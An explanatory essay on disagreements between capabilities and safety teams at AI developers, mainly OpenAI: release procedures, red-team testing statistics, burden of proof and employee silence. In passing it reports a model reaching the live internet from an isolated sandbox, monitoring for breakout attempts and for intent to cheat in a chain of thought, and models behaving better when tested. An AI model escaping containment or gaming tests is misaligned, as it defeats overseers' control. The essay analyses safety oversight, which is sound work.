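# Open and suppressed disagreement between capabilities and safety teams at AI developers

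## Who are the capabilities and safety teams, and where do their decisions meet?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text, code and images and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. Their capabilities teams work on making each new model more able or turning it into a product. Their safety teams work on finding, measuring and reducing the harm a model could do. Both handle the same model, often in the same week, and their work meets when the company decides whether to release the model to outside users, when to do so, and with what limits.

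The teams sometimes disagree about that decision, and about earlier ones on how to train and design the model. Some disagreements reach the executives who decide, some are only discussed between colleagues, and some are never voiced. Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI, because more has leaked from that company and it has published more about its procedures, so the amount of coverage is a poor guide to how much conflict each company has.

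### What the two kinds of team do

Some capabilities researchers choose training data or compare small experimental runs to decide which changes to try at full size. Others run reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Product engineers connect the finished model to other software, cut the cost of running it and fix what users complain about.

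Safety work is more varied. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a survey of the field, describes most of the jobs that a developer's safety staff do. Some write and run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Some do red-teaming, which means posing as an ill-intentioned user and trying to get forbidden help from the model. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside the model, because its answers alone may not reveal deception. Others remove dangerous material from the training data. Safety staff also write up the results. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, led the writing of safety reports for 12 releases of its most advanced models, according to the news site Voice of Sikkim's summary of his essay in *The Atlantic*.

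The line between capabilities and safety work is blurred, as preference training shows. People, or another model, compare several answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer then adjusts the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini class this as research on preventing harm, and OpenAI's entry for OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists it among the company's methods for dealing with risk. But people also prefer answers that are correct and do what they asked, so the same training makes a better product. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for the most severe risks, includes among its possible safeguards a model that follows instructions reliably, "even when vague", which a product manager would also want.

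Safety staff need capabilities skills too, because some safety tests require them to make a model as good as they can at something dangerous. OpenAI's testers, for example, use a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that rule, preference training can count as capabilities work or safety work, and an engineer who wants a model to be both helpful and harmless is doing both. They also observe that many people in the field use a narrower idea of safety, which centres on catastrophes and treats bias or privacy as marginal. OpenAI's framework is similarly narrow. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave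 injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI handles risks from persuasion elsewhere. An employee's serious concern about a model can therefore fall outside the framework's review.

People also move between capabilities and safety work, and companies reorganize their teams. OpenAI's former head of preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left that post and became an intern on a team building healthcare applications, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had shut the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety,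 Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that different people lead the work in each subject. Constantin concluded that no single team now sees the full range of risks, but this is hard to judge from outside because Jain may see it.

### From training to release

OpenAI's path from training to release is the easiest to follow in detail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides it into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model may move to the next stage.

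In the research stage, staff train and test the model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment without live internet access. Monitoring software looks for attempts to break out or get around safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), likely violations of critical security boundaries go to safety, security and research staff together. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Working staff can therefore initiate a decision to stop at this stage. The arrangement was tested in September 2026, when a model reached the live internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. According to the company's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitoring system flagged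 the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning. Training of its most advanced models resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

Test results can also change training before anyone discusses a launch. OpenAI's framework has two danger levels. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, and needs safeguards during development. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, the framework requires it to halt further development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that, after a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming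 model. Later that month it reported that a significant number of research workloads were on hold until their computing environments met a stricter standard.

Next, OpenAI's own employees use the model for practical work. The framework can apply at this stage too. For example, it covers agents (software that acts with some independence) that only OpenAI's staff use, if they are a substantial advance in capability. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has also monitored all internal use in which a model can operate tools.

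Before release, each model the framework covers goes through automated tests with thresholds set in advance. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, which judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical level. The group can ask for a deeper study before it decides. If the model has reached either level, the group also needs a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions.

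Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in the framework's wording has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the last word inside the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. Directors of OpenAI's restructured company must also consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this duty the most important concession won by the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

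A tester's objection must therefore get into a report, survive the group's discussion and its chair's ruling, and appear in the recommendation before it reaches the person who decides. Somebody can shorten or soften it at each step.

When OpenAI launches a model, it publishes a safety report called a system card. Under its framework, the company commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each risk category and its reasons for releasing the model, but it may redact information.

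These rules date from April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for the details of who decides. In August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

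Elsewhere, it is often less clear who has the final say. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that most companies kept wide discretion over major steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive whose job is to manage risk, three others scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median was zero. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, this executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, judged with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left approval to corporate governance bodies and named no single executive. The scores are based on documents, and a company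 may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

### Where the teams compete

Both teams need the same computer chips. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, and chips used for monitoring aren't available for serving customers or training the next model. In the August 2026 pause, secure computing environments became scarce too, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when moving work into them. Leadership has to decide how to divide these resources, since the framework makes it responsible for resourcing safety work.

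The teams also compete for testing time. Automated tests fit a fast schedule, but a deeper study may involve outside experts or laboratory work, so asking for one can mean asking for a later launch. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It also asks the Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which gives the schedule a slight advantage before any argument begins.

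The conflict is easiest to see in decisions about when to launch. By November 2026, OpenAI was saying publicly that its new requirements slowed its releases and that it had held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. But in a lawsuit filed that month, California alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet ruled on the allegation. OpenAI's framework also lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the other company.

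The two teams' decisions also meet in the design of the model. Many current models write out a chain of thought, the text they produce while working toward an answer. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves this intention out, so safety staff have a stake in design choices that a capabilities team might prefer to make on performance alone.

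The teams can also argue over the wording of the safety report. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger level by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, with no fixed formula. Two people who accept every number in a report can still disagree over whether a weakness belongs in the summary or under limitations, and over what counts as enough evidence.

### Five states of disagreement

Suppose a model is due out on Thursday, and a safety tester named Ines has tried 200 times to get it to help with malicious software. Six attempts got past its safeguards. Her findings go to her manager, then into the Safeguards Report, then to the advisory group and the executive who decides.

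1. Real agreement: Ines thinks that six failures in 200 are tolerable, because a second filter will catch most of them. She approves the report.
2. Disagreement withheld: Ines thinks that the launch should wait two weeks for a repair. She keeps this to herself and approves the report.
3. Disagreement voiced but not passed upward: Ines asks her manager for the two weeks. The manager leaves the request out and writes that minor failures remain.
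4. Disagreement heard and overruled: the request reaches the executive, who reads it, accepts the risk and releases the model on Thursday.
5. Disagreement made public: Ines tells a journalist about the six failures and the delay that she wanted.

The model can be released on the same Thursday whether Ines keeps quiet, her manager drops her request, or the executive reads it and says no. In the first two cases, the disagreement is suppressed because the executive never had the chance to answer it. In the third, her objection is overruled, and the executive can be asked to defend the choice. A better channel for raising concerns might have got Ines's request to the executive when her manager dropped it, but it wouldn't help her once the executive had read and refused it.

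A public statement can follow any other kind of disagreement and doesn't by itself show which kind preceded it. In an October 2026 essay, Robinson argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then repairing them makes periodic failures inevitable. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The exchange shows that Robinson disagreed by the time he wrote, but we would need to know what he told whom, and when, to tell whether his objections had been suppressed or overruled.

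Real agreement and withheld disagreement are the hardest pair for an outsider to tell apart, because both produce the same documents. In both cases, Ines approves the report, the advisory group sees no objection, and the system card is identical. The framework's list of what OpenAI publishes does not include staff dissent.

Even outside evaluators with access to a developer's internal systems see little of the disagreement between its capabilities and safety teams. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some of its models and internal systems. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI said that assessors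 can ask to speak to staff whom it has not approved in advance. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, quotes terms under which Apollo Research, one of the four, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Access to the chat would be most useful for finding objections that a manager failed to pass on, since Ines's request for two more weeks might well be there in writing. If she never typed or spoke a doubt, an outsider could learn of it only from her, and she may not have decided whether it was a disagreement or just unease before a launch.

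## How can two teams study the same model and reach different conclusions?

Suppose Ines's tests had gone better. She tried 300 times to get the model to help with malicious software, and it never did. She still wants to wait, but Tomas, who manages the launch, reads the same results and wants to release the model on Thursday. Both have read the results correctly and are acting in good faith.

The teams may have different estimates of how often the model will fail once millions of people use it. They may share an estimate but disagree about how bad a failure would be compared with delaying the launch. Or they may agree that nobody knows the failure rate, but disagree about who has to produce more evidence before launch. More testing can settle a disagreement about the failure rate, but not one about how much harm is acceptable in exchange for an earlier launch.

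### What 300 clean tests show

If a model fails at rate p and each attempt is independent, the chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model that fails 1% of the time, the chance of no failures in 300 attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Statisticians commonly rule out a failure rate at 95% confidence if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. Ines's test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones.

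Doctors have a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three. After n cases without the event, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who might conclude that a complication didn't happen because they had not yet seen it.

A 1% limit allows up to 100,000 failures in 10 million uses, though the true number could be zero. Tomas can truthfully report that the model never failed in the test, while Ines can add that the test doesn't rule out 100,000 failures. She would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure to lower the limit to 1 in 100,000. Kaur (2026) gives the exact numbers of trials in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab.

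| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 100 |

People also disagree about whether a clean run or a single failure deserves more weight. Kaur's answer depends on how rare the harm is. A test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set of harmful requests, might be used to judge whether a model fails at a given rate or half that rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run is strong evidence for the lower one, cutting the odds of the higher rate to about 7% of what they were. Even one failure favours the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time should have failed about five times. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean run only cuts the odds of the higher rate to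 77% of what they were, while one failure raises them by 54%. Tomas would be right to stress a clean run when looking for common harms, and Ines a single failure when looking for rare ones.

These calculations make the test look more informative than it is, because testers often write many prompts from a few templates, and similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together. With 25 prompts in each family of similar prompts and a correlation of only 0.1 between them, Kaur's correction reduces 300 prompts to the equivalent of about 88 independent ones. By the rule of three, the limit would then be roughly 3.4%, though Kaur warns that this adjustment is only approximate.

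A test also gives little evidence about requests unlike the ones in it. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts could still be close to what real attackers write. Ines and Tomas can accept every result in the table of 300 attempts and still disagree about how well those results predict what will happen with next week's users.

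Testing with an expert attacker takes less effort than running 300,000 prompts. Suppose the attacker adapts to the model's answers and breaks through 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. Kaur calculates that one failed attack is then worth as much as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list aimed at a harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. If the attacker instead breaks through 85% of acceptable models, a failed attack provides very little evidence about whether the model is unsafe or acceptable. Testers can measure the success rate against unsafe models by trying the method on a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur finds that AI companies often have such models but almost never publish the result.

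Medical reviewers face the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of treatments, advises them to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

### What a mistake would cost

Now suppose Ines and Tomas agree on a failure rate of 1%. A simple rule is to release the model if the probability of a failure times the loss from one is less than the benefit. Suppose the average benefit of one use is 1. If Tomas puts the loss from a failure at 50, the expected loss per use is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, which is less than 1, so he releases the model. If Ines puts the loss at 500, the expected loss is 5, so she holds it back.

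A disagreement about how much testing is enough can also come from different estimates of harm. Tomas puts the loss from a failure at 50, so release makes sense to him at any failure rate below 2%. Ines puts it at 500, so she needs a rate below 0.2%. If both want 95% confidence that the rate is low enough, then by the rule of three he needs about 150 clean trials and she needs about 1,500. The 300 clean attempts are twice what he needs and a fifth of what she needs.

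Ines and Tomas might choose such different figures because they count different people's losses. Tomas may be thinking of refunds, repairs and bad publicity, and Ines of people whose computers are attacked by someone using the model. *agent-risk* (2026), a proposal for assessing changes to AI agents, says a risk estimate should name the people affected and define the loss. It also warns that a company could pick a loss figure that favours approval, and recommends declaring the figure and the decision rule before anyone reads the results. This protection is only partial at OpenAI, because the final judgment of a model's danger level follows no fixed formula.

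Starting beliefs matter as well as losses. In one of Kaur's examples, releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Someone who starts at even odds and wants to tell a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate needs 915 trials without a failure before release is the better bet. By the same formula, someone who starts at ten to one in the model's favour needs 458. A capabilities researcher who has seen the last five models launch without a disaster may reasonably start with more favourable odds than a tester who has spent the month breaking this one.

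The rule is too simple for real launches. It leaves out what the company could learn by waiting two weeks, and it counts 10,000 small harms as equal to one harm 10,000 times the size, which many people reject when the large harm is irreversible. But a company that declines to write down a loss figure still assumes one when it releases a model, because releasing at an agreed 1% chance of failure only makes sense if the harm from a failure is less than 100 times the benefit of a use.

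### Can testers leave the values to someone else?

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether researchers can avoid value judgments. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that they can't. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

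The 95% level in Ines's test is a choice of this kind. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's statement that there is nothing sacred about the usual levels. Ruling out a 1% failure rate at 99% confidence takes about 460 clean trials, so someone from a field that conventionally uses 99% would call her 300 inadequate.

One objection is that Ines should report the probability and leave the value judgments to whoever makes the decision. She would write "at most 1%, with 95% confidence", and the executive would decide whether that is good enough. OpenAI's procedure works roughly this way. The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin defended a similar division of labour for science in general.

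Rudner anticipated the objection and answered that to report a probability is to accept the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which takes a value judgment of its own. This reply is weak, because Ines could give a range and say how unsure she is of it. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion on practical grounds for scientists who advise decision-makers.

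The philosopher Heather Douglas gives a better answer, which is that researchers take these risks long before they have a probability to report. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) discusses a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver at least three times, and reported different numbers of tumours each time: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't agree on how to classify the slides, so they took majority votes.

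A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as healthy will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Counting them all as cancerous will raise some false alarms, and industry may pay for unnecessary rules. After the 1990 reading, Maine relaxed its regulation. Regulators who saw only the totals could not have weighed these risks themselves, because the pathologists had already done so when they classified each slide.

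Douglas finds the same problem in choosing a method and in interpreting results. The rat study had about 50 animals at each dose, too few to detect a 1% rise in cancer. Rats at the lowest dose showed no significant increase. Some scientists took this as evidence of a safe dose, while others replied that the study was too small to detect an effect, as in the argument over the 300 clean tests.

Some AI responses are hard to classify as failures or successes. A model might refuse to write malicious software but explain which part of an existing program to change. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out three ways of counting failures: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any other failure to refuse, or all of those plus gibberish. A safety tester and a product manager could choose different methods in good faith and report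 different failure rates for the same model.

Ines still can't count an answer as harmful just because she wants a delay. Douglas allows values to settle how much evidence we need, given how bad an error would be, but values are not evidence that an answer was harmful. The objection to Rudner is still good practical advice up to a point. Ines can list the clear failures and the borderline ones separately, so the executive can see whether the decision depends on the borderline ones. But she can't leave every judgment to the executive, because she chose what to test and when to stop looking.

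### Who has to prove what

Ines and Tomas might agree that the failure rate is between zero and 1%, and agree about the harm, but they still need a rule for deciding whether to release the model on Thursday if they learn nothing more. If Ines must show that the model is unsafe, her 300 attempts without a failure don't show that, and the model is released. If Tomas must show that it fails less than once in 100,000 uses, he needs nearly 300,000 more trials, and the model is held back. Shifting the burden of proof can therefore reverse the decision even if neither of them changes their mind about the model.

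A burden of proof gives teams a default when they haven't agreed on how bad each mistake would be or on the starting odds. If they had agreed on both, they could use Kaur's formula to work out how much evidence to collect, and they wouldn't need a burden of proof. One could therefore argue that it is just a rough way of stating how bad each mistake would be. But it also settles who must find the staff and computing power for further tests, and who gets their way if time runs out.

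Capabilities and safety researchers may judge the same model by different standards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which tries to show that a system can do something, with safety research, which tries to show that it won't do something even under attack. One success shows that a model can solve a problem, but no single demonstration proves that it will never help a criminal, and a model might behave better when it detects a test. The paper adds that mainstream research rewards good average performance, while safety research has to limit the worst cases. A safety researcher would therefore want to examine the failures even of a model that scores 99.9%, a result that would satisfy most product teams.

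Navaie argues that those who claim a model is safe should bear a heavy burden of proof, and that the evidence should be stronger where a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse. Taken literally, this could block every release, since Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can fully assure the safety of a general-purpose model. So a company that puts the burden of proof on Tomas has to tell him how much evidence is enough.

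In practice, the two fields also differ less than this contrast suggests. In a small pilot, Navaie checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals and behaviour compatible with human values. Only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. When the question is whether a model *can* do something dangerous, safety testers have the easier claim to prove, because one reproducible success is enough.

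The burden of proof can also shift within one company. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms puts it on whoever wants to carry on. The company was also cautious over Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level, which put the burden in the same place. But OpenAI requires a Safeguards Report only after its advisory group has judged a model dangerous enough to need one, so that rule requires evidence of danger first.

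Staff may not notice when the burden of proof has moved to those who doubt that a system is safe. Engineers who opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger later said that managers had wanted proof that it was unsafe. Some doubts are also too vague to meet a burden of proof. Before an April 2025 ChatGPT update, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt only that the model was slightly off.

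### How people cooperate without agreeing

People who disagree about all of this still have to produce a model and a safety report together. Historians and sociologists of science have studied how other groups worked together despite their disagreements, and some of their findings apply to AI companies.

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989) studied the early twentieth-century work of a zoology museum in Berkeley. Its director wanted evidence about evolution, amateur naturalists wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid. They didn't need to agree on why the animals mattered, because they all worked with the same specimens and filled in standard forms. Star and Griesemer called the specimens and forms boundary objects because each group could use them for its own purposes while everyone still recognised them.

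A shared benchmark works similarly. A capabilities researcher uses the score to choose between two training runs, a safety researcher uses it to estimate a risk, and neither has to accept the other's reason for caring about it. A safety report can also be a boundary object, but it works less well as one. The director and the trappers could go on disagreeing about what a specimen was for, whereas an executive has to settle on one reading of the report and act on it. If Ines and Tomas both sign a report that says "minor failures remain" but mean different things by it, they hide their disagreement from the executive, who needs to know about it.

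The historian Peter Galison (1997) used a comparison from anthropology, likening cooperation among physicists who built instruments, ran experiments or worked on theory to trade between two peoples. Two peoples can trade even if they value the goods for completely different reasons, and they often develop a simplified common language to do it. Galison called the places where such exchanges happened "trading zones".

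Capabilities and safety teams trade too. A safety team might accept a launch date in return for a stronger filter, or give up a week of testing for more computer chips. Shared terms like "refusal rate" let them make these trades without agreeing on what makes a model safe. But traders can normally refuse an offer they dislike, and an advisory group that leadership can overrule has little to withhold. The two teams also use the same software and staff move between them, so Ines and Tomas already understand each other well and have less need of a simplified language than Galison's physicists did.

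Karin Knorr Cetina (1999) found that particle physicists and molecular biologists had different ways of establishing what they know, which she called epistemic cultures. The physicists put great effort into measuring the errors and limits of their own detectors, while the biologists tended to vary a failed procedure until something worked. An AI researcher who tries 20 changes to the training and keeps the one that raises the score is working like the biologists. A safety tester who asks what the test could have missed is closer to the physicists.

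If the teams have such habits, those habits would help explain why Tomas sees 300 clean tests as a result while Ines sees them as a start. But Knorr Cetina's physicists and biologists trained separately and used very different equipment, whereas Ines and Tomas may have taken the same courses. Their jobs alone could produce the same difference, because Tomas is held responsible for a late launch and Ines for a missed danger. If Ines took over Tomas's job and soon began to argue as he does, that would suggest the job explains their disagreement.

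### What AI researchers told interviewers

The closest evidence on the cultures of AI research comes from interviews about whether AI systems will do AI research themselves, with each generation helping to build a better one. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers, whom they found through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations. They interviewed the 25 who agreed for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other firms or nonprofits.

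Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to it, while the academics more often expected major obstacles. All the company researchers said they regularly discussed the subject at work, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. The academics had often given it little thought. One PhD student said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

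Each group had reasons to trust different evidence. A former company researcher described watching models improve for years while arguments that they would stall proved false. Academics pointed to AI's long history of unfulfilled promises, and one professor said colleagues treated criticism as a sign of knowledge. Some of the difference may arise because people who expect rapid progress often leave universities for companies. More sceptical participants also noted that companies have investors to impress.

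In this sample, the people least worried about automated AI research were largely academics. The company researchers expected faster progress, which made the risk look more serious to them. These answers count against the idea that people who build powerful models play down the danger.

The interviews also revealed a problem with using a fixed threshold to settle these disputes. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit observed that the more concrete a limit on AI development is, the less closely it tracks the danger it is meant to prevent. Ines and Tomas could both check whether a model met the pass mark on a benchmark, but Ines could still think a model that passed was unsafe.

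Fourteen percent of those invited took part, and the sample wasn't random. Field alone worked out the themes from the transcripts, and the team used the AI model Claude to sort people's positions into categories, so another reader might have classified some answers differently. More importantly, Field and colleagues compared companies with universities, so their findings can't show how two teams inside one company differ. They list all 11 current and former company researchers as "research scientists", without saying who worked on capabilities and who on safety. They also asked about a general danger that company leaders were happy to discuss, which is easier to bring up at work than a reason to delay an upcoming launch.

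## Why do disagreements inside a company go unspoken?

Suppose Ines has decided that Thursday's launch should wait two weeks. She can ask for the delay, resign, or approve the report and keep her opinion to herself. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how people make such choices when an organisation they work for or buy from gets worse. He called leaving "exit" and trying to change things from inside "voice".

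Nigeria's state railway ran badly for years, and Hirschman argued that competition from trucks had made it worse. Economists would normally expect competition to force an improvement, but the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, moved their goods to trucks. Because public money covered the railway's losses, its managers could tolerate losing the business and no longer had to listen to the complaints.

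An AI company could lose its critics in the same way. An OpenAI employee wrote in an online forum that many people who fear an AI catastrophe refuse to join the company, and that those who join and care a great deal often become stressed and leave. If so, a launch may draw fewer objections than the last one only because the people who would have objected have left.

Hirschman thought that loyalty could encourage people to speak up, because loyal members stay and object where others would leave. But he also thought objecting works best when the organisation knows that its members could leave. An executive who is sure that an employee will never resign risks less by rejecting her objections. Hirschman wrote much less about people who stay and say nothing, and later researchers have concentrated on them.

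### When is an objection worth making?

A simple model shows why someone might care about a danger and still keep quiet. (This is a model in the economist's sense, a small calculation.) Ines speaks if

p × V > C

where p is the chance that her objection changes the decision, V is how much she values the change, and C is what speaking costs her personally. The cost might be an awkward meeting, a worse performance review or a reputation for being difficult. Suppose V is 100 and C is 10. If Ines thinks she has a 5% chance of getting her two weeks, speaking is worth 5 to her and costs 10, so she keeps quiet. At 20% it is worth 20, and she speaks.

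Most of the benefit of a delay would go to strangers, while only Ines would suffer for asking for it. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) pointed out that silence can damage a company's decisions and still make sense for an employee who expects the manager to react badly. So staff who stay quiet aren't necessarily cowardly or indifferent.

*Sounds of Silence*, a short version of an article the management researchers Morrison and Milliken published in 2000, traces widespread silence to two beliefs that staff come to share: that speaking up is dangerous, and that it is futile. In the speaking-up model, danger raises C and futility lowers p. Either can keep someone quiet, but they need different remedies. Two of Ines's colleagues, Priya and Omar, both value the delay at 100. Priya thinks the executive might well listen, but is afraid of what her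 manager would do. Omar isn't afraid of anyone, but no longer believes that requests make a difference.

| | Priya | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing the decision | 20% | 1% |
| Personal cost | 30 | 4 |
| As things stand | Silent (20 < 30) | Silent (1 < 4) |
| Company halves the personal cost | Speaks (20 > 15) | Silent (1 < 2) |
| Company adds five points to the chance | Silent (25 < 30) | Speaks (6 > 4) |

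A credible promise not to punish objectors would help Priya but not Omar, who would need to see executives answer objections with reasons and sometimes change a decision because of an objection. Anonymous reporting reduces the risk to the person objecting, but it can also make the objection less likely to succeed, because nobody can ask an anonymous tester exactly what went wrong on the fourth attempt.

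Morrison and Milliken argue that managers give staff much of their reason to think speaking up is dangerous or futile. People dislike negative feedback, and managers tend to find it less accurate and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. Many managers also believe that employees are self-interested, that senior management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy company. A manager with these beliefs will consult people who already agree with him and attribute objections to self-interest. For example, when Ines, a safety tester, asks for two more weeks, Tomas might think she is trying to make her own team more important.

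Employees interpret management's behavior together, often from second-hand stories. In one of Morrison and Milliken's examples, somebody objects to a plan and later misses a promotion. Colleagues connect the two events, rightly or wrongly, and soon everyone believes that the company punishes dissent. If management ignores a few suggestions, staff may conclude that it ignores them all.

Mistakes like these are hard to correct. Ines's true chance of getting the delay may be 20%, but if she believes it is 5%, she won't ask and won't find out. Her managers may take her silence for agreement. Morrison and Milliken's account is a theory built largely on other people's research, and we can't learn from it how common such mistakes are at AI companies. They expected silence to be worse in companies with many layers of management, and shared beliefs to form more easily where the same people work together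 for years. AI companies grow quickly and lose staff often, which might slow the spread of such beliefs.

### Rules that people follow without calculating

Few people calculate the expected value of speaking up before a meeting. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate*, a study of silence at work, notes that the usual remedies assume employees deliberately weigh the risks and benefits of speaking up. Some may stay silent without weighing them at all.

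Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, described beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate that people take for granted and rarely examine. Their four studies began with interviews at a large corporation, where staff were reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. They identified five such beliefs:

- Criticising a plan means criticising the person who made it. If Ines's manager agreed the launch date, asking to move it feels like an attack on him.
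- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others, so a review meeting with executives in the room is the wrong place to raise a new problem.
- People who speak up harm their careers.

Some of these rules are sensible in ordinary work. A manager who hears about a problem privately can often fix it faster than one who has to defend himself in public. The rule about solid data is more troublesome in safety work, where a warning is often most useful before anyone can prove it. The OpenAI testers who felt in April 2025 that a ChatGPT update was slightly off had no data to support their concern and no fix to propose, so if they had followed the rule strictly, they would have waited until they had both.

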